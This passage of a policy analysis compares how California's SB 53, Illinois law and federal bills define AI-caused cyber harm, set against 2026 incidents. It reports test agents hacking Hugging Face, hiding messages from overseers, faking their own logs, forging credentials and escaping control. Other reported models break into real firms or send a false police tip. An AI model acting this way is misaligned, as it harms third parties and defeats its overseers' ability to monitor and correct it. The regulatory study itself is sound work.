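| July 9–13 | Agents broke into outside systems, chiefly Hugging Face's |
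| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to the activity, which it then linked to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. They took 17,600 hacking actions in the five days from July 9, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly's background paper. Pho says about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and passwords. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services.

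The intrusions meet most of the definition of catastrophic risk. Breaking into a company's servers and taking private data is a cyberattack on any ordinary reading, unless the word requires hostile intent. Even if it does, there is evidence that some agents knew they were doing wrong. One reasoned that its conduct was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part.

The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have had meaningful supervision. OpenAI's staff intervened on July 5, which the company could call oversight, but the team handling the incident did not know about the message board, and agents had rebuilt it by July 8. The monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

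The agents also evaded their developer's control, which the definition lists separately and without requiring autonomy. The intrusion falls short of the definition only in the amount of harm. OpenAI and Hugging Face have reported no injuries and no loss near $1 billion, so neither the catastrophic risk category nor the loss-of-control category applies.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

If OpenAI owed California a report, the most likely reason is the deception category, which has no casualty or damage threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. They also forged administrator credentials, according to OpenAI's timeline.

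OpenAI could reply that breaking into a system is different from deceiving its owner, and that the messages were meant for other agents. The altered logs are harder to explain this way, because staff rely on logs to see what a model has done.

The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit software. Some of the hidden communication also happened during training, before these tests began.

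The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But it also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company could argue that the danger came from the test conditions rather than the product. That argument is incomplete, because the statute covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it.

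There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the intrusion, but the state disagreed. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". "Threshold" fits the casualty and damage figures better than it fits deception, and the office may have looked mainly at those figures. No court has considered the question.

If the category did apply, the developer would have had 15 days from discovery to report, but SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge within a company counts. If the period began in late May, when an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access, a report might have been due in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If it began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion, the deadline would have been August 4. The Attorney General later disputed part of this chronology,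 alleging in a complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's tests and the October disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the three break-ins it found came from six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April.

In the worst of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. In another, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

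Nobody supervised these intrusions as they happened. They are less clearly "cyberattacks" than in OpenAI's case, because the models mostly believed their targets were part of an exercise. They fall far short of meeting the harm test. They also don't fit the deception category, since Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal or had deliberately tried to escape.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This is troubling because SB 53's reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If the victims don't notice an intrusion, a developer that rarely checks its logs can learn of it months late and still meet the deadline.

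In October came a longer list of smaller events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- getting around limits on the model's own web tool.

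Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Anthropic said the events had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

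Running commands on someone else's server could be a cyberattack, and taking data without paying for it might be theft if a person did it. A false police tip is neither, which shows that a model can cause trouble for a public body without doing anything the statute names. The Haiku model involved also may not have passed the computing threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models.

| Event | Cyberattack or listed crime? | No meaningful human oversight? | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion? | Single incident? |
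|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Doubtful: at least 17 victims |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Yes | Probably not met: people approved the main stages | None known | Doubtful: about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, unless intent is required | Yes | None known | Probably |
| Anthropic's test incidents, disclosed July 2026 | Probably, unless intent is required | Yes | None known | No: three separate incidents |
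| Actions disclosed in October 2026 | Only some | Probably | No | No |

### Reporting an event and assessing a risk

Reporting depends mostly on what happened, so a break-in that does its victim almost no harm can be unreportable. It can still matter for risk assessment, which depends mostly on what could happen next, because it can be good evidence that a model could do much worse.

| Event | California | New York | EU code |
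|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign | Report: no. Risk to assess: weak evidence | Same as California | Report: yes, if the breaches were serious. Risk to assess: yes |
| GTG-1002 | Report: no. Risk to assess: yes, if a model could manage without the approvals | Same as California | Report: probably. Risk to assess: yes |
| Hugging Face | Report: the state said no, but the deception category is arguable. Risk to assess: yes | Report: arguable on the same wording, within 72 hours. Risk to assess: yes | Report: probably, though the testing exemption is in dispute. Risk to assess: yes |
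| Anthropic's test incidents | Report: no. Risk to assess: yes | Same as California | Report: probably for the worst one, subject to the same exemption. Risk to assess: yes |
| October disclosures | Report: no. Risk to assess: weak evidence | Same as California | Report: probably not. Risk to assess: mainly as loss of control |

New York's June 2025 reporting rule, which set no minimum loss, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion more easily, but the legislature had replaced it by then.

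After GTG-1002, a developer could still have argued that an unsupervised attack on a catastrophic scale was not yet foreseeable. Anthropic's own report described Claude's false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The developer's argument became much weaker eight months later, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found unknown flaws, shared them and divided up the work over several days with nobody in charge.

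The Hugging Face intrusion leaves the size of the possible loss uncertain. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and many companies use the platform to share models and data. If the agents had set out to destroy or alter what they could reach, the damage might have been many times greater, but nobody has published an estimate. A developer's assessment has to consider both whether a model can act alone, for which there is strong evidence, and whether it could do $1 billion in damage, on which there is little evidence.

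California may still learn something from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large frontier developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. If OpenAI reassessed that risk after July, it should have sent the state a summary.

The companies have treated the events as evidence of risk, whether or not they meet the reporting definitions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with software tools. It estimated that the same monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then alerts a person.

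### How California responded

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that it does not aim to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in. That is a fair description of the statute, and few people would want companies to report every minor incident to the state. But the response does not fully answer the criticism, which concerned an attack that an AI company's own models had carried out on someone else.

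Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Governor Newsom's office answered critics by noting that he had signed SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's yearly review does not cover the harm definitions, so updating them requires a new bill.

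Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, regrets the compromise. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He is probably right about reporting. The vetoed bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model autonomously did something no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It set no minimum loss for such a report.

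It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, argued that SB 1047 would have required audits and further measures against loss of control. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

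Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the intrusion, then sued OpenAI in November. Supporters of SB 53's threshold can cite the lawsuit as proof that an unreported incident can still be punished, but the companies had already made this incident public before Bonta acted.

### Is the reporting threshold too high?

The main argument for a high threshold is that a government office can handle only a limited number of reports. Anthropic's October list shows how many odd but minor things models do on real websites. If each one led to a filing, officials could overlook the serious cases. Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also warn that lawmakers who respond too early may lock in policies that do not work.

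The public has also learned more from voluntary disclosure than it would have from a report required by SB 53. OpenAI published its first account a day after it linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and later published a full technical report. A mandatory report could have been a few sentences long and would have been exempt from public records requests.

But when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to reveal. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed, according to Mission Local. OpenAI also set the terms for outside study of the July intrusion. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

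The statute's own findings also support the critics. According to them, prompt reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The incident in which a group of models broke out of a test and hacked another company is a clear example, and the state learned of it from the news.

A carefully drafted rule also seems unlikely to produce as many reports as feared. If developers had to report whenever an unsupervised model broke into another organisation's systems and obtained private data or passwords, Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs would have produced three reports. The number could grow as companies give more work to agents, but the rule would exclude most of the October events. The $1 billion figure could remain for risk assessment, where it does less harm because the developer is considering what might happen.

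OpenAI's August 21 proposal to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation is close to this. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and the worst of Anthropic's incidents, but not the two 2025 campaigns. Constantin adds that OpenAI wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

OpenAI's request for more regulation surprised people because the company had lobbied against SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's view that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI has already paid for much of the monitoring, while a smaller rival might struggle with the cost. That is a reason to consider which developers a new duty should cover, but little reason to keep the current reporting rule, since filing a report costs far less than monitoring every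 training run.

The request also came late, because California's legislature had to pass most of the year's bills by August 31, ten days after OpenAI published its post. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California will need, which suggests that lawmakers had not yet widened the rule. An amendment would need a new bill in the legislature that convenes on December 7, 2026.

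## How do other laws and proposals define cyber harm?

Illinois has copied California's cyber clause, and most recent proposals in Congress are based on it too. The most important departure is in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that also counts some kinds of help for human attackers as cyber harm. Britain, China and South Korea have no law that defines cyber harm from advanced models.

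### Illinois SB 315 and its audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same thresholds and autonomy condition as California's definition, so helping a person with a cyberattack does not count. As the law firm Akerman describes them, the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and harm involving other software also match California's.

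Davis Wright Tremaine lists fraud among the crimes that count when a model commits them unsupervised. Neither the bill's text nor Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists it. Davis Wright Tremaine may be using "fraud" as shorthand for theft by false pretense, which is one kind of fraud.

Illinois's reporting rule is at least as hard to trigger as California's. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Applying the rule to the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore have raised the same difficulty.

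Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists among the bill's main duties. An auditor could ask every year for records of the hacking tests in a company's framework, while California's Attorney General might learn that a company had skipped them only after something went wrong. But the audit does not widen the bill's definition of cyber harm, so an auditor may have no reason to ask whether a model could help human attackers unless the company's framework mentions it.

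SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its core requirements, including the audits, start a year later. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer the law.

Illinois has also planned for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency must list any federal rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then meet those Illinois duties by following the federal rules. If Congress adopted a broader definition of cyber harm, the developer might need only one assessment, based on the federal wording.

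New Jersey's bill A 5275 departs further from California's approach. It sets its threshold at 25 deaths and does not mention cyberattacks. Like the first version of New York's RAISE Act, it relies on autonomous criminal conduct, so a cyberattack would have to qualify as a crime to be covered.

### How cyber capability became a federal concern

The federal government defined cyber risk from AI before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered models that could pose a serious risk by "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". "Enabling" included helping human attackers, and the definition set no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their safety tests to the government. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds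 in later American bills to this order.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a high score on a hacking test did not by itself give the government power to stop a release.

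Claude Mythos Preview made the issue more urgent in April 2026. Anthropic gave vetted defenders access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* quotes Anthropic's account of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" that the model found. Anthropic also wrote that it was alarming to see the world heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. This warning covered more than hacking, but the vulnerabilities gave governments a concrete reason for concern.

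In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes it as a pivot towards overseeing the most powerful dual-use models, those with both civilian and military or criminal uses, at least where national security is concerned. The same month, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of what Fable could do with software flaws. The federal government was already acting on cyber capability without a statutory trigger, and nobody had to show that Fable might kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

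The summer's intrusions then gave Congress examples of models attacking without a human attacker. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were proposing policies amid concern about developers losing control of their models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that models were "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes". They asked for mandatory federal standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

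The new interest also had causes other than cyberattacks. LaCasse relays reporting that the main Senate negotiation owed much to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the researcher had warned that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that by November, lawmakers had formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation.

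### The earlier Senate bills

Congress had considered cyber risk from frontier models before Mythos. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill grouped cyber risks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones and would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most advanced models. It lapsed a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

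The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance. The bill refers to "adverse AI incidents", which include a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure. It sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require the model to act autonomously, so a gang's use of a model against a power grid could count. An attack on a chain of shops might not, unless it also involved another kind of incident the bill lists, such as a loss of control.

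The bill has not passed, and it would not override state law. At the time, Senator Ted Cruz was pressing for federal rules to prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This disagreement has affected every federal proposal since.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4. The draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would require them to publish frameworks and risk reports and to hire licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. It would also bar states for three years from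 making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Grande's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (2026).

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes how broad the draft was, with material on AI literacy, the workforce and international standards. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned its frontier model provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This bill keeps California's figures, its definition of property and its three exclusions, but changes the conduct that counts:

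| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for a human attacker | Counts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Counts for those and for a "cyber weapon", if the help is not publicly available |
| Unsupervised attack | No meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No meaningful human "oversight or intervention" |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable in every case |
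| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable in every case |

The bill does not define "cyber weapon". Self-spreading ransomware would probably qualify, and an exploit written for a power station's control system might. It is doubtful that a persuasive phishing email would. A model that only advised a gang on which companies to attack probably would not be covered, because the help must be with the "development or release" of the weapon.

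The bill's weapons clause requires only that the model's help be "not publicly available", while California's requires it to be "expert-level". A developer might argue that help is publicly available if a rival's chatbot offers it. The bill's separate exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as a source, but the weapons clause does not repeat that rule. A court might read the two provisions together. If it did not, each release of a capable open-weight model could narrow what the clause covers.

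Suppose a gang uses malware that a frontier model wrote, directs every step of the attack itself, and destroys $3 billion of property in a single incident. SB 53 probably does not cover the attack, but the FRONTIER Act probably does, provided the malware counts as a cyber weapon and the gang could not have got equivalent help elsewhere. Neither would cover the same attack if it destroyed $900 million of property.

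The reporting rule is a larger change. "Loss of control" has no casualty condition, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer could dispute whether a model that briefly works around one restriction is out of control.

### What the FRONTIER Act's trigger sets off

Under the bill, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A developer counts as large if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

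The bill treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. For a model that is good at hacking, the verification organisation would have to compare its value to security teams with the damage criminals might do with it. The bill does not explain how to make that comparison.

The government could also intervene directly. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work like this:

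- A verification organisation that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.
- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It lasts up to 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

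Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would create a new power, but it would also limit improvised action like that taken against Fable 5 in June, because no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

As introduced, the bill would have overridden state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would override. For autonomous intrusions, the bill would have replaced a narrow state reporting duty with a broader federal one and prevented states from going further.

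Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could change the definition of harm, including cyber harm. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The Senate negotiations

At a July 30 hearing partly about AI cyber threats to communication networks, Senator Amy Klobuchar promised that she and Majority Leader John Thune would advance an AI bill after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). It is unclear whether the bill would cover cyberattacks. Gold reports that when Cruz described the negotiations in September, he referred to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He may have been giving examples,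 since the senators had not released a text.

The proposal would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a model, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A duty of care is stricter than SB 53 because describing a risk honestly would not be enough.

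The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the draft left out cyberattacks, it could remove California's cyber trigger without replacing it, depending on how the two clauses were worded.

By late September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz saying that a committee could take up the bill only after the election. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to a deal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

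Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks that month, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework describes what she wants in a bill and has no legal effect. Although it uses the word "catastrophic," she would not necessarily adopt California's figures.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to block a model

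In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It also named "offensive cyber operations" as one of four risks that every covered developer should test for. That phrase is broader than California's cyber clause because it includes operations carried out by people. The framework would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, if their developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so it would cover some models that SB 53 does not.

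Anthropic then put its ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

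The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

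The draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. It would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Critics objected to using California's thresholds to decide whether the government can block a model before anyone uses it in an attack. In SB 53, the thresholds determine what a company has to assess and report. Under a blocking law, officials might have good evidence that a model can break into hospitals unsupervised but be unable to prove that the next attack would harm 51 people.

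Mowshowitz (2026) presents and answers Anthropic's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, wrote that the threshold came directly from California law and would not excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". More generally, he argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse.

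Mowshowitz responded that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. He thought complaints that the thresholds were too high had always been valid, and that the Hugging Face intrusion now gave critics a real example.

The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same problem because its emergency orders also depend on California's figures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, noted that the provisions with real force apply only at 50 casualties or $1 billion. Its author suspected that the drafters had set the thresholds as low as they thought they could, and was glad to have any.

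Cimino is right that a power to halt a product needs a limit, and the June restrictions on Fable 5 showed why a developer might fear an open-ended power. But a high threshold is a poor safeguard against abuse in cyber cases, because officials would have to forecast property losses, which hacking tests do not measure, and show that the harm was imminent. Time limits, a fast hearing and a duty to publish reasons would restrain the government without requiring that forecast.

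### The bills of December 2026

The newest federal bills rely more on testing and on standards that a regulator can change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block unacceptably dangerous models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
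- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could matter most for smaller cyber losses. If a model broke into a company while trying to finish a test, the victim might have a claim without having to show $1 billion in damage. Most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months.

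These approaches need reliable tests, some of which do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would depend on methods nobody had developed.

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the executive branch is acting without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

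### Britain, China and South Korea

All three countries joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Its signatories said they were "especially concerned" about risks from advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not define a cyberattack or create any legal duties.

Britain has no frontier AI statute that defines harm. Its AI Security Institute tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, but developers cooperate voluntarily. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but it applies to the person responsible and does not require companies to assess what their models might do.

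China's closest equivalent is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. It describes AI that makes attacks easier by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code or producing phishing emails. It covers help for human attackers more explicitly than any of the American state laws, and it sets no minimum loss. But the framework is guidance, so AI that fits the description does not trigger a reporting duty or a fine.

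South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It does not define cyber harm. The act also lists "high-impact" uses of AI, including in energy and drinking water, but the rules for these uses cover AI that helps run such services, not AI that attacks them.

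### Are the definitions converging on California's?

| Text | Cyber harm it names | Help for a human attacker | Size of harm | Effect on state law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Unsupervised cyberattack | Not covered | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion | Not applicable | Signed; core duties start in 2028 |
| New Jersey A 5275 | None by name; covers autonomous crime | Probably not covered | 25 deaths | Not applicable | Proposed |
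| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Threat to critical infrastructure | Probably covered | No figure | None | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unsupervised cyberattack, or help with a cyber weapon | Partly covered | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion | Overrides state frontier AI rules | In committee; Trahan has revised it |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | "Catastrophic risks" | Text not released | Text not released | Would override state AI laws | Stalled |
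| Anthropic's draft | Cyberattack | Unclear | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion | Overrides disclosure, evaluation and reporting rules | Anthropic is revising it |
| China's governance framework, 2024 | AI that makes attacks easier | Covered | No figure | Not applicable | Guidance |

California, New York and Illinois now use almost the same cyber clause, and CSIS found that the American bills it compared all used high thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Copying helps developers by letting them prepare one assessment for several states, but it has also spread California's gaps to legislatures that never debated them separately.

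Federal drafters began with the same definition but have started to change it. Of the recent American texts in the table, only the July version of the FRONTIER Act clearly counts help with a cyber tool. It also requires reports of small losses if a model is out of control. But it still uses California's figures for risk assessment and emergency orders.

Only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a separate category for critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws treat an attack on a power grid like an attack on any other target.
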